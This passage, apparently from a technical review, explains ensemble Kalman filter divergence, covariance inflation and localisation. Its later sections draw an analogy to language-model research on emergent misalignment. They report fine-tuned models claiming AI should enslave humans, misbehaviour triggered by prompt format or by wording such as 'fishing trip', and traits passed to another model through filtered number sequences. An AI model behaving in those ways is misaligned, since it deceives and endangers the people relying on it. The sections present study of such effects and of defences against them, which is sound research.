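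Raanes and colleagues see this feedback as the method's main advantage. Corrections that aim only to remove the average bias do not respond to the observations, so they cannot detect that the spread was too small at the previous step. In Bocquet's tests on the Lorenz model, a version with localisation was stable at every ensemble size and needed no tuning. It was slightly less accurate than a filter with the best possible fixed inflation when observations were frequent, and more accurate when they were rare.

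Bocquet, Raanes and Hannart (2015) assumed a perfect model throughout *Expanding the validity of the ensemble Kalman filter*, and found that the finite-size filter's original hyperprior needed changing when the forecast dominates the observations. The filter starts from the same hyperprior at every update, so it cannot accumulate evidence that the model is persistently wrong. Raanes and colleagues therefore combined it with a second inflation factor that carries over from one cycle to the next. In a test with an imperfect model, the combined method gave consistent but moderate gains in accuracy over other adaptive methods.

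### Catastrophic filter divergence

In 2010 Harlim and Majda described a different failure, which they called catastrophic filter divergence. The forecast grows until its numbers are too large for the computer to represent (machine infinity), while the real system stays within its normal range.

In *A mechanism for catastrophic filter divergence in data assimilation*, Gottwald and Majda (2013) reproduced this divergence with a five-variable version of the Lorenz model. The filter had six members and observed only one variable, with a small noise variance of 0.01. In the run they describe, it tracked the truth well for about 55 time units. For the next three or four, its estimates looked like normal states but were no closer to the truth than a randomly chosen state. The estimates then grew without limit, and the run ended at time 62.

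The trouble starts when the members line up with each other, which makes the sampled covariances between variables much too large. The filter corrects an unobserved variable by the innovation times

covariance with the observed variable / (P + R)

where P is the observed variable's forecast variance. Suppose that P is 0.04 and the sampled covariance is 0.5. With R = 0.01 the ratio is 10, so an innovation of 0.5 moves the unobserved variable by 5. With R = 1, the same innovation moves it by only 0.24. A large enough correction produces a state that the real system would never reach. The model then pulls this state back towards normal values so quickly that the numerical method, which advances in fixed time steps, becomes unstable.

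This kind of divergence requires precise observations, whereas ordinary divergence gets worse when observations are noisy. Gottwald and Majda saw the most blow-ups when the noise variance was near 0.025. In their runs, the risk of a blow-up was the same at every cycle, regardless of earlier cycles. In the spiral account of ordinary divergence, by contrast, the error builds up gradually. Shorter time steps made blow-ups rarer. Using 400 ensemble members prevented them, as did localisation that kept covariances only between the nearest variables.

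Unstable numerical methods may not be the only cause. *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters* (2015) reports that Kelly, Majda and Tong found a system that loses energy over time, yet for which an ensemble filter provably blows up with large probability. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) tested remedies on a strongly turbulent version of the Lorenz model. The plain filter blew up in all 100 trials, and a filter with constant inflation blew up in 18. A filter with adaptive inflation never blew up, and its adaptive inflation switched on an average of about 98 times per trial.

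## Inflation of the forecast spread

Weather centres routinely widen their ensembles, without waiting for signs of divergence. In 2011 Whitaker and Hamill wrote that every ensemble Kalman filter in weather prediction compensated in some way for errors the ensemble missed. Several of these methods are forms of inflation, which differ in where and how much spread they add.

### The kinds of inflation

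Multiplicative inflation multiplies the forecast variance by a factor λ, usually slightly above 1:

P becomes λ × P

In an ensemble, the forecaster multiplies each member's distance from the mean by √λ, which multiplies all the variances and covariances by λ. With λ = 1.21, a member 2 degrees above the mean moves to 2.2 degrees above it.

Additive inflation gives each member its own random perturbation, with an average of zero. If the perturbations have variance q, then

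P becomes P + q

on average. This does the same job as process noise in a single Kalman filter. It can also create spread in directions where the ensemble has none, which multiplication can't do.

Relaxation methods act after the update and restore part of the spread that the observations removed. Zhang and colleagues proposed relaxation to prior perturbations in 2004. It blends each member's deviation from the mean after the update with its deviation before:

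new deviation = (1 − α) × analysis deviation + α × forecast deviation

At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 1 the observations move the mean and leave the spread as it was.

Whitaker and Hamill proposed relaxation to prior spread, which blends only the sizes. At each grid point,

new spread = (1 − α) × analysis spread + α × forecast spread

where the spread is the ensemble's standard deviation. The forecaster then multiplies every deviation at that point by whatever factor produces the new spread.

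Suppose three members have deviations of −1, 0 and 1 before an update and −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after it. With α = 0.5, perturbation relaxation averages the two sets, giving −0.75, 0.2 and 0.55. Spread relaxation enlarges the updated deviations by 59%, giving about −0.80, 0.64 and 0.16.

Relaxation adds the most spread where observations have reduced it the most. If P and R are both 1, an update reduces the spread from 1 to 0.71, and spread relaxation with α = 0.8 raises it to 0.94, an increase of 33%. If R is 100, the update hardly changes the spread, and the same α increases it by only 0.4%.

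Adaptive inflation sets λ from the innovations while the filter runs, so nobody has to choose a value beforehand.

### The gain that inflation preserves

The water tank shows what multiplicative inflation does to a filter that would otherwise stop responding. The model has a constant temperature and no model-error variance, so each reading adds 1/R to the inverse of the variance. Inflation divides the inverse variance by λ before each reading:

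new inverse variance = previous inverse variance / λ + 1/R

The inverse variance stops growing when inflation removes as much as each reading adds. The variance after an update is then R × (1 − 1/λ). It also equals R × K, so the gain settles at

K = 1 − 1/λ

With λ = 1.1 the gain never falls below 0.09, and with λ = 1.5 it never falls below 0.33.

The same formula shows why inflation amounts to the age-weighting spacecraft engineers used. The newest reading contributes 1/R to the inverse variance, the one before it 1/(λR), the one before that 1/(λ²R), and so on. With λ = 1.1, a reading loses half its weight in about seven cycles. *Efficient Data Assimilation for Spatiotemporal Chaos* likewise describes inflation as a discount on past observations, which makes the filter ignore sufficiently old ones.

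Without inflation, the tank's filter needed a hundred readings after the heater's sudden jump to move its estimate halfway to the new temperature. With an inflation factor of λ = 1.1 it needs eight, and with λ = 1.5 it needs two.

The table gives the settled values for R = 1. The third column is for a quantity that really is constant, and the last two are for Schmidt's ramp, which rises by 1 at every step.

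| λ | Settled gain | Readings in a plain average of equal accuracy | Lag behind the ramp | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 201 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 21 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 5 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |

A filter with a gain above zero can still be miscalibrated. On the ramp with λ = 1.1, the lag stops growing at 10, but that is still 33 times the reported standard deviation. The lag falls within one reported standard deviation only when λ reaches about 2.3. If the quantity is constant, the filter is underconfident. With λ = 1.1, its reported accuracy is that of an average of 11 readings, but its actual accuracy is that of an average of 21.

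If the model makes errors grow or shrink by a factor m at each step, the gain instead settles at 1 − 1/(λm²), provided that λm² is above 1. Otherwise the gain falls to zero despite the inflation. With m = 0.9, for example, λ must exceed about 1.23 to keep the gain above zero. A zero gain does no harm if the real errors shrink as the model predicts, but a filter whose model wrongly damps its errors can still become unresponsive.

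### Whitaker and Hamill's experiment

Whitaker and Hamill compared the methods on a simplified model of the global atmosphere with two pressure levels, roughly 2.5 and 10 kilometres up. They generated the "truth" with a version of the model that represented up to 42 waves around the globe. The filter's forecasts came from a coarser version that represented up to 31, so the missing detail was the only model error.

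Whitaker and Hamill simulated observations at 1,022 sites, using the locations of real weather-balloon stations in the Northern Hemisphere and mirroring them in the Southern. Every 12 hours, each site reported the heights of the two pressure levels with a typical error of 10 metres. The filter had 20 members and used localisation. Whitaker and Hamill let the filter settle for 50 days, then averaged the results over 1,000 updates. They combined the errors in wind and temperature into one figure, in metres per second.

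Of three multiplicative methods that need tuning, relaxation to prior spread had the lowest errors and was the least sensitive to a badly chosen setting. Relaxation to prior perturbations had the next lowest errors, followed by a constant λ. At its most accurate setting, each method still had slightly less spread than error, so the filter was a little overconfident.

Perturbation relaxation produced very large errors when α went above its best value. At α = 1, observations no longer change the members' deviations, which grow under the model every cycle until the fastest-growing pattern dominates them and the ensemble loses its spread in other directions. The tendency toward fast-growing patterns was already visible at the best α, where the ensemble's spread grew by 19% between updates, compared with 7.6% for spread relaxation and 6.5% for constant inflation. Fast growth is useful in moderation,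 since forecast errors grow quickly too.

For additive inflation, Whitaker and Hamill started the coarse model from the true state many times, ran it for 12 hours, and recorded how it then differed from the true state. At each update they drew 20 of these error patterns at random, subtracted their mean, scaled them, and added one to each ensemble member. Additive inflation on its own performed better than any multiplicative method on its own.

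Combining additive inflation with spread relaxation did better still. The lowest error, 8.6 metres per second, came with α = 0.5 and the error patterns scaled up by a factor of 1.4. A real forecaster can't collect such patterns because the true state is unknown, so Whitaker and Hamill also tried the differences between states 12 hours apart in a run of the coarse model. The lowest error rose only to 8.8.

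### Which inflation suits which error

Whitaker and Hamill argued that the combination works because the two methods compensate for different errors. They concluded that multiplicative inflation suits errors from the assimilation itself, such as sampling error, and that additive inflation suits errors in the forecast model.

Sampling error removes a fraction of the variance at each update that depends on the gain. By the approximate formula in the previous section, a 20-member ensemble loses about 2.6% of the variance when the gain is 0.5 and about 0.1% when it is 0.01. A multiplicative factor can restore the lost variance if it is larger where observations have more effect, as it is in spread relaxation.

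Model error adds an amount of variance that does not depend on the observations. Suppose the forecast variance is 1 before an update, the model leaves existing errors unchanged, and the model error variance Q is 0.1. If the observation error variance R is 1, the update reduces the variance to 0.5, and the next forecast variance should be 0.6. Multiplicative inflation would need a factor λ of 1.2 to reach it. With R = 0.1, the update reduces the variance to 0.09 and the next forecast variance should be 0.19, which requires λ = 2.1. With R = 10, the required λ is 1.11. Adding 0.1 gives the correct variance in all three cases, whereas λ has to change with R.

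Whitaker and Hamill tested the rule by removing one source of error at a time. When they ran the filter with the same fine model that had generated the truth, only sampling error remained, and multiplicative inflation alone beat every mixture of the two methods. When they instead raised the ensemble from 20 members to 200, model error dominated, and the mixtures all did worse than additive inflation alone. This is good evidence for the rule, although it comes from a single simplified atmosphere with one kind of model error.

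In the two tests, the lowest error was roughly 3.4 metres per second with the perfect model and roughly 7.8 with the coarse model and 200 members. Most of the error in the original runs therefore came from the coarse model, and even well-tuned inflation left most of that error in place.

Hamill and Whitaker (2005) had found a similar pattern in *Accounting for the Error Due to Unresolved Scales in Ensemble Data Assimilation*. Additive inflation was the most accurate of the methods they tried. It closed about 40% of the gap between an older method with a fixed forecast covariance and a nearly perfect system. Adding perturbations with unrealistically large spatial patterns gave worse results.

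Weather centres adopted both kinds of inflation. In *Representing model uncertainty in data assimilation (using ensembles)*, Whitaker, Pegion and Hamill describe the US system, which used spread relaxation with α = 0.9, along with random samples of the difference between a 48-hour and a 24-hour forecast for the same time. They also summarise a Canadian comparison in which additive inflation had a bigger effect than any of several methods that varied the forecast model.

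Relaxation also works with machine-learned weather models. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) applied both kinds in a realistic assimilation system, and the spread stayed roughly constant in all but one configuration, where it fell for two days before recovering. The cause of the drop is unknown, but similar dips seem to be common in ensembles of machine-learned models.

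Other fields also use inflation. *Reconstructing Rayleigh–Bénard flows from temperature-only measurements using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) describes a filter that estimates the motion of a heated fluid from its temperature alone. Even with localisation, the filter needed inflation to keep its gain above zero. It inflated the spreads of temperature and vorticity (the fluid's local rotation) separately, each in proportion to how much the last update had reduced it.

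### The costs of too much inflation

A uniform λ produces too much spread where there are few observations. Frequent updates remove the extra variance over a well-observed continent as fast as inflation adds it, but nothing removes it over an unobserved ocean. If λ is 1.1 and updates come every 12 hours, the variance of an unobserved quantity grows 300-fold in 30 days, unless the model's dynamics limit it. Whitaker and Hamill cite this excess to explain why uniform inflation performed worse than additive inflation in an earlier comparison.

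The excess spread matters when an observation arrives. With P = 300 and R = 1 the gain is 0.997, so the filter adopts the reading almost entirely, including its noise. The covariances with neighbouring regions are also 300 times too large, so the filter may make large corrections to places the instrument did not measure.

Like Schmidt's compensation, inflation lets in unnecessary noise if the model is right, even where observations are plentiful. Raanes and colleagues list cases in which the ideal λ is exactly 1, meaning no inflation. One is an ensemble of unlimited size, and another is a linear system in which the members outnumber the unknowns and the filter adds no random noise. Both assume a correct model, and weather centres never meet these conditions.

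A forecaster who tunes λ for one observing network may have to tune it again for another. λ sets the filter's memory as a number of update cycles, so the memory in hours depends on how often observations arrive. With λ = 1.1 and updates every 12 hours, a reading loses half its weight in about 3.6 days. If a new satellite allows updates every 6 hours and nobody changes λ, this falls to 1.8 days, even though the atmosphere and the model are the same. Raanes and colleagues say that general guidelines for λ are hard to find and that tuning it for each application can take considerable resources.

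In a good ensemble, the covariances reflect the day's weather, so a reading on one side of a storm corrects the forecast in the right places on the other side. Additive inflation dilutes these covariances because its random perturbations are unrelated to the day's weather. The perturbations also grow more slowly than real forecast errors. Whitaker and Hamill reduced these problems by adding the perturbations one cycle early, which gave the model 12 hours to shape them and lowered the error by a further 2–3%.

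### Setting λ from the innovations

In 2007 Jeffrey Anderson proposed estimating λ while the filter runs. If λ is right, the average squared innovation should equal λ × P + R. For a single innovation, the value that fits best is

λ = (innovation² − R) / P

With P and R both 1, an innovation of 3 gives λ = 8. Like Jazwinski and Bailie's rule for Q, this estimate is weak because it relies on one innovation. If P is 0.01 and R is 1, an innovation of 1.5 gives λ = 125, and noise alone produces innovations larger than that, in either direction, about 13% of the time.

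Anderson's method therefore treats λ as uncertain. It gives λ a normal distribution, carries that distribution from one cycle to the next, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each innovation. Suppose P and R are 1, and the distribution for λ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A single outlier, such as an innovation of 3, then moves the most probable λ only to about 1.03, though a run of large innovations can move it much further.

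Anderson's later version, in *Spatially and temporally varying adaptive covariance inflation for ensemble filters* (2009), uses a separate λ for each unknown in the model. Anderson tested it on two small models, one dominated by sampling error and the other by model error. In both, it estimated the mean and variance better than other inflation methods.

In Whitaker and Hamill's experiment, this version needed very little tuning to be about as accurate as spread relaxation at its best setting. In a full global model, Anderson's method produced the most inflation over densely observed regions such as North America and Europe, much as spread relaxation would. This agreement between two quite different methods supports Whitaker and Hamill's view of where an ensemble needs extra spread.

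The estimate of λ is accurate only if R is. If an instrument is noisier than R implies, its innovations will be larger than expected, and the method will raise λ as if the ensemble spread were too small. This raises the gain and gives the noisy instrument more weight.

A forecaster can also fit the inflation factor to past data. *Auto-differentiable data assimilation* (2026) learns it this way, along with the parameters of the forecast model.

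### Stability without accuracy

Most adaptive methods come without any proof that they work. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation*, by Tong, Majda and Kelly, describes one that does have a guarantee. The filter monitors the typical size of its innovations and the size of the sampled covariances between observed and unobserved variables. If both are below set thresholds, it adds nothing. If either exceeds its threshold, it computes the gain with extra variance, equal to

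constant × innovation size × (1 + covariance size)

The theorem applies to models that lose energy when they are far from their normal range, as the Lorenz models do. For any positive thresholds, the average squared size of the ensemble members stays bounded for all time, which rules out catastrophic filter divergence.

An estimate can stay bounded and still be useless. In the strongly turbulent Lorenz runs, the adaptive filter's estimates stayed bounded, but their typical error was 24.5, compared with 12.9 for a crude estimate that uses only the system's long-run statistics and the latest reading. The thresholds help explain this. The innovation threshold alone switched on the extra inflation only after the forecast of the observed variable missed by about twice that variable's natural standard deviation, and by then the filter had already lost track of the system.

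Adding a constant inflation of 0.1 to the variances reduced the error to 11.9, slightly below that of the crude estimate. A constant of 0.02 reduced it to 8.5, but without the adaptive part, 42% of the runs with that constant blew up. The constant part therefore provided most of the accuracy, and the adaptive part made it safe to use a small constant. In weak turbulence none of the filters blew up, and constant inflation reduced the error from 0.89 to 0.22 with or without the adaptive part.

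Other proofs cover accuracy, but for narrower cases. *Error analysis of the projected PO method with additive inflation* (Takeda, 2025) proves error bounds, valid for all time, for an ensemble filter that observes only part of the Lorenz model. The proof relies on additive inflation, which keeps some variance in every direction.

### Instruments that respond nonlinearly

In *CAR-EnKF*, Jiang, Tao and colleagues (2026) criticise ordinary inflation as an empirical correction that ignores the cause of the overconfidence. They address one cause, an instrument whose reading is not proportional to the unknown quantity.

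Suppose an instrument measures the square of the unknown. Near a value of 1, its reading changes by about 2 for each unit of change in the unknown, but near 3 it changes by about 6. If the forecast is 1, and the forecast variance P and observation error variance R are also 1, the filter uses the slope of 2 and computes a gain of 0.4 and a new variance of 0.2. Now suppose the reading moves the estimate to 3. With the slope of 6 at 3, the same gain gives a variance of 2.1, about ten times the 0.2 that an ordinary filter would compute.

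Jiang and colleagues have the filter recalculate the variance at its new estimate. If the total variance is larger than before the update, as it is here, the filter rejects the update and keeps its forecast. They also replace ordinary inflation with an extra term in the expected innovation variance. The term is zero for a linear instrument. Its strength rises when a running average of the squared innovations is above the filter's predicted value and falls when it is below. Unlike inflation of P, this term lowers the gain, and it prevents overconfidence by limiting how much each reading reduces the filter's variance.

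They ran 1,000 simulations of each of two problems and compared their method with standard filters that used a fixed λ of 1.05. In one problem, a robot moving in a circle had to map 150 landmarks and find its own position among them. Repeating the variance calculation reduced the error by about 20%, and the full method reduced it by about 50%. In the other problem, the filters had 50 members and received observations, with very little noise, of the squares of 20 of the 40 variables in the Lorenz model. The full method reduced the error by more than 99%.

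The second result comes from conditions that favour the new method, since a square does not reveal a variable's sign and the precise readings make the standard filter very confident. Jiang and colleagues also did not tune the standard filters' λ for each noise level. The improvement on the Lorenz model ranged from about 10% to 99.95% across the noise levels they tried, and it was smaller when the readings were noisier. They argue that in the limit of extremely noisy readings, the difference remains only because a λ of 1.05 harms the standard filters.

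The Lorenz tests used a perfect forecast model, and the robot's filter knew the correct motion equations and noise levels. *CAR-EnKF* therefore shows that a filter can do without ordinary inflation when the overconfidence comes from the instruments. It does not show what the filter would need if the forecast model were wrong.

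## Limiting the reach of each observation

Inflation restores spread that an ensemble has already lost, while localisation addresses one of the main causes of that loss. In a small ensemble, unrelated quantities look related by chance, so the filter uses a reading of one to adjust its estimate of the other.

### Correlations that arise by chance

Suppose 25 forecasts each give a temperature for Bristol and a wind speed for central Chile. The errors in the two are unrelated, so their correlation should be zero. But with only 25 forecasts, those that are warmer in Bristol will usually happen to have slightly stronger or weaker winds in Chile. For N forecasts, the typical size of a chance correlation is 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.20 for 25 forecasts and 0.07 for 200.

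A thermometer reading in Bristol therefore changes the filter's estimate of the Chilean wind. If the sampled correlation is r, the reported variance of the wind falls by a fraction

r² × P / (P + R)

where P and R belong to the Bristol temperature. With P = R and 25 members, this is about 2% on average. The real error moves the other way. The correction has no connection with the true wind, so it only adds noise, and it raises the average squared error by the same 2%.

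These small losses add up because weather centres use millions of readings. Suppose thermometers in 100 unrelated places report one after another, each with P = R. If their chance correlations with the wind are independent, the share of the wind's variance that remains is about

(1 − 1/(2(N − 1)))^100

which is 12% with 25 members and 78% with 200. The correct share is 100%, since none of the readings contains any information about the wind.

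The 12% is a little too pessimistic because the readings also reduce each other's reported variances, so the later ones have less effect. Allowing for this raises the figure for 25 members to about 23% and leaves the figure for 200 at 78%. The real squared error of the 25-member filter has grown by about a third, to nearly six times the reported variance. Inflation could raise the reported variance again, but it would not remove the noise that the 100 readings added.

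### Tapering and local updates

Forecasters usually localise by multiplying each sampled covariance by a factor that depends on distance. The factor is 1 at the observation and falls to 0 at a chosen radius. The standard function, which Gaspari and Cohn published in 1999, looks like a bell curve but is exactly zero beyond the radius. A simple approximation is exp(−4d²/L²), where d is the distance and L is the radius, with the factor set to 0 beyond L. If L is 1,000 kilometres, the factor is 0.78 at 250 kilometres and 0.37 at 500, and a thermometer in Bristol has no effect on the estimate for Chile.

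Hamill, Whitaker and Snyder (2001), in *Distance-dependent filtering of background error covariance estimates in an ensemble Kalman filter*, used an example with two grid points to explain much of the benefit of limiting each observation's reach. Sampling error is large relative to the true covariance when the true correlation is weak. With 25 members, the typical sampling error is 0.04 for a true correlation of 0.9, but 0.20 for a true correlation of 0.1, which is twice the correlation itself. Errors at distant places are usually only weakly correlated, so most of the long-range covariance estimated from a small ensemble is noise.

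In *Review of “Covariance Localization” in Ensemble Filters*, Hamill used 25 members of a 200-member global ensemble to map correlations with one location. The map had many patterns with no apparent physical meaning, and a single observation would have changed the analysis all over the globe. After tapering, the 25-member map resembled the one from all 200 members.

Tapering also lets the filter make corrections that a small ensemble otherwise rules out. In the earlier example of London and Paris, the two-member filter raised its estimates for both cities by 1.2 degrees, although only Paris needed correcting. If a taper halves the covariance between the cities, the filter raises its estimate for Paris by about 1.9 degrees and for London by only 0.4.

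The local ensemble transform Kalman filter (LETKF), which Hunt and colleagues introduced in 2007, applies the same idea to the observations. It computes a separate update for each grid point from the observations within the radius, and it divides each observation's R by the distance factor. For an instrument 500 kilometres away with a factor of 0.37, an R of 1 becomes 2.7. If P is 1, the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

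### The costs of a short radius

A taper weakens real correlations along with the chance ones. If the true correlation is ρ, the factor that minimises the average squared error is roughly

ρ² / (ρ² + 1/(N − 1))

For a true correlation of 0.1, this is 0.19 with 25 members and 0.67 with 200. A larger ensemble can therefore use a longer radius, as Houtekamer and Mitchell found in experiments that Hamill reviews.

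A short radius can also break physical relations between variables. Away from the equator, the wind depends closely on how steeply the pressure changes from place to place. Tapering changes the slope of a pressure correction, so the corrected wind and pressure no longer match. The mismatch is larger, relative to the correction, at shorter radii. Hamill notes that it may also make the spread grow more slowly between updates, in which case localisation can cause some of the overconfidence it is meant to prevent.

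Some instruments don't fit the method well because their readings have no single location. A satellite, for example, may measure radiation from a whole column of air. *Divergence of the Ensemble Transform Kalman Filter (LETKF) by Nonlocal Observations*, published in 2020, tests this on a Lorenz model with 80 grid points. The filter had ten members, a perfect forecast model and one reading per cycle, which combined the values of all points within a certain width of the centre. When the reading covered essentially one point, the filter never diverged at any radius tested. With wider readings, it diverged least often when the radius was close to the reading's width.

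If the radius is shorter than the observation's width, the filter fails to correct some of the points that contributed to the reading, and if it is longer, the filter uses poorly sampled covariances to correct points that did not contribute. A longer radius caused no divergence when the ensemble had 80 members, which supports this explanation. However, the best radius was much shorter than the observation's width when the reading gave less weight to points further from the centre, so matching the two is not a general rule.

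Anderson, who proposed adaptive inflation, also devised a form of localisation that needs no measure of distance. It runs several ensembles side by side and compares their gains for the same pair of quantities. If four ensembles give similar gains of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, Anderson's formula keeps 97% of the correction. If the gains are 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0, it keeps none. Hamill worries that the method could also remove real corrections where the ensembles happen to disagree.

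### How many members a large system needs

*Ensemble Kalman filter in high dimensions* (Tong, 2018) gives conditions under which, for linear models, a small ensemble's reported uncertainty covers its real error. If the ensemble's covariances fade with distance throughout the run, a localised filter needs a number of members proportional to the logarithm of the number of unknowns. Going from a million unknowns to a billion then requires only 50% more members.

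Tong found that a filter can work without localisation when most of the uncertainty lies in a few directions. The number of ensemble members it needs is then proportional to the number of those directions, which was between 10 and 30 in a model with a turbulence-like spread of energy. The filter also uses additive and multiplicative inflation.

The localised result depends on the covariances being short-range. The filter computes its corrections from tapered covariances but applies them to members whose covariances are not tapered, which creates a bias that is small only if the long-range covariances are already small. Tong could verify the conditions directly for an equation with strong damping and a weak current, but not for one with weak damping and a strong current, where information travels further before dying away.

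### Narrow training with broad effects

A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so training it on one task can change its answers on any other. It has no covariance matrix that a developer could taper to limit this effect.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, link it to unlearning as well, so training a model to lose something specific can also have side effects elsewhere.

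The size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets. They tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. They divided each change in the rate of bad answers by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 20% to 40% counts as 0.25. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size.

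For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. Those models hardly changed, so the effect came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. Ministral had the highest score, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, which may account for some of its bad answers. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may come from its unusual architecture, which limited how much of the network fine-tuning could change. Each combination was trained only once.

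A developer can easily miss such changes by testing the wrong behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no bad answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, yet the discrimination score rose by 0.18. Results can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of that recovery came from a difference in answer length.

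These side effects differ from the chance correlations in an ensemble, which would be different in a new ensemble and weaker in a larger one. Emergent misalignment has appeared in many model families, and larger models do not reliably avoid it. Anderson's method would probably not filter it out, because several copies of a model trained on the same bad data might well agree. The effect seems to come from real links between behaviours inside the network. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises one explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who argue that learning to behave badly in general takes a smaller change to the weights than learning to behave badly on one task only, and is also more stable.

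### Attempts at containment

A very small update can have a broad effect. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. At rank 1, the addition to a weight matrix is the product of a column b and a row a, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training 8,192 numbers instead of about 17 million. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that a single rank-1 addition was enough to cause broad misalignment.

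The rank of an update does not limit which prompts it affects. A rank-one update adds baᵀ to a matrix, which changes the matrix's output for an internal signal x by b times the dot product of a and x. The change is always along b, but it occurs for any prompt whose signal has a component along a. Similarly, a small ensemble can correct a forecast in only a few directions, but its corrections can still reach around the world.

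Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences for use during fine-tuning. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. A defence that worked like localisation would leave the bad answers in the trained subject and prevent them elsewhere. They also tested whether the defences interfered with harmless learning, using algebra problems in which the usual operators had swapped meanings. The table averages their results over the four subjects and the three levels of the algebra test. All figures are percentages from single runs.

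| Defence | Bad answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject | Correct answers with swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34 |
| Penalty for changed output probabilities | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 |
| Penalty for changed internal signals | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34 |
| Adding an "evil" signal during training | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35 |
| Telling the model to be evil during training | 11.5 | 34.6 | 36 |
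| Mixing in 5% ordinary examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 34 |
| Mixing in 5% selected examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 36 |

The penalty on output probabilities, known as a KL penalty, compares the new model with the original on the training examples themselves. It therefore limits change everywhere, including in the subject the developer wants to teach, and works more like a lower gain than a taper. On the swapped operators, it prevented the model from learning almost anything. But on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 45% with the penalty and 42% with ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty may therefore impede learning most when a task contradicts what the model already does.

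The "evil" signal is meant to supply the bad trait during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. It gave the lowest rate of general misconduct, but it failed in a separate test with reinforcement learning. In that test, training without the signal raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With a weak signal, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%.

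Mixing in other examples comes closest to localisation, because it preserves the model's other behaviour without changing the lesson. Kaczér and colleagues deliberately misaligned models on other subjects, then chose good answers to which those models assigned much lower probabilities than a well-behaved model did. In effect, they used earlier cases of emergent misalignment to work out which behaviour needed protection.

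But a model can do well on general questions and still give bad answers to questions that resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no bad answers to the standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were bad.

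They found the same pattern with mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the figure was 25%, and it was still 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. The questions had nothing to do with programming. Mixing had limited where the bad answers appeared, but this depended on the prompt's format rather than its subject. The mixtures that Kaczér and colleagues used might have similar gaps.

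### Distance inside a network

A forecaster can read the distance between two places off a map, and because of the physics of the atmosphere, that distance usually indicates how closely their weather is related. A developer has no such map of a network, though some researchers are trying to infer one from the network's internal signals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the signals a test question produces before fine-tuning can predict how well-behaved the model's answer will be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also tries to explain emergent misalignment through the similarity of a model's internal representations. If such predictions hold up, a developer could at least tell before training which behaviour to test or protect.

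A person's sense of what is related is a poor guide to what an observation will affect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The experimenters removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, although nobody reading the numbers would have seen any connection to its behaviour.

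Even with a good map, a developer would not always want a short radius. If a reviewer corrects a model for inventing a court case, the correction should also stop it from inventing medical studies. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. This correction did not reach far enough, because the models could then behave well on the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code. Similarly, an LETKF with too short a radius leaves some of the points that contribute to a reading uncorrected.

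A self-training loop should limit how far the model's own mistakes spread while letting a reviewer's corrections spread widely. A forecaster can set a different radius of influence for each type of instrument. To do the same, a developer has to keep the model's outputs separate from the reviewer's corrections in the training data, and needs a training method that limits the influence of each differently. A uniform limit on how much the model can change would weaken the effect of the corrections as well as the mistakes.

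## Model-error terms in weather forecasting

Inflation and localisation change how much weight a filter gives each observation, but they do not change the forecast model. A model that forecasts temperatures too low today will do the same tomorrow, however well the filter uses today's readings. Forecasters therefore also try to represent the model's errors directly.

Random model error changes from one forecast to the next and averages to zero, while systematic model error, or bias, keeps the same sign for weeks or years.

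### Why bias needs its own remedy

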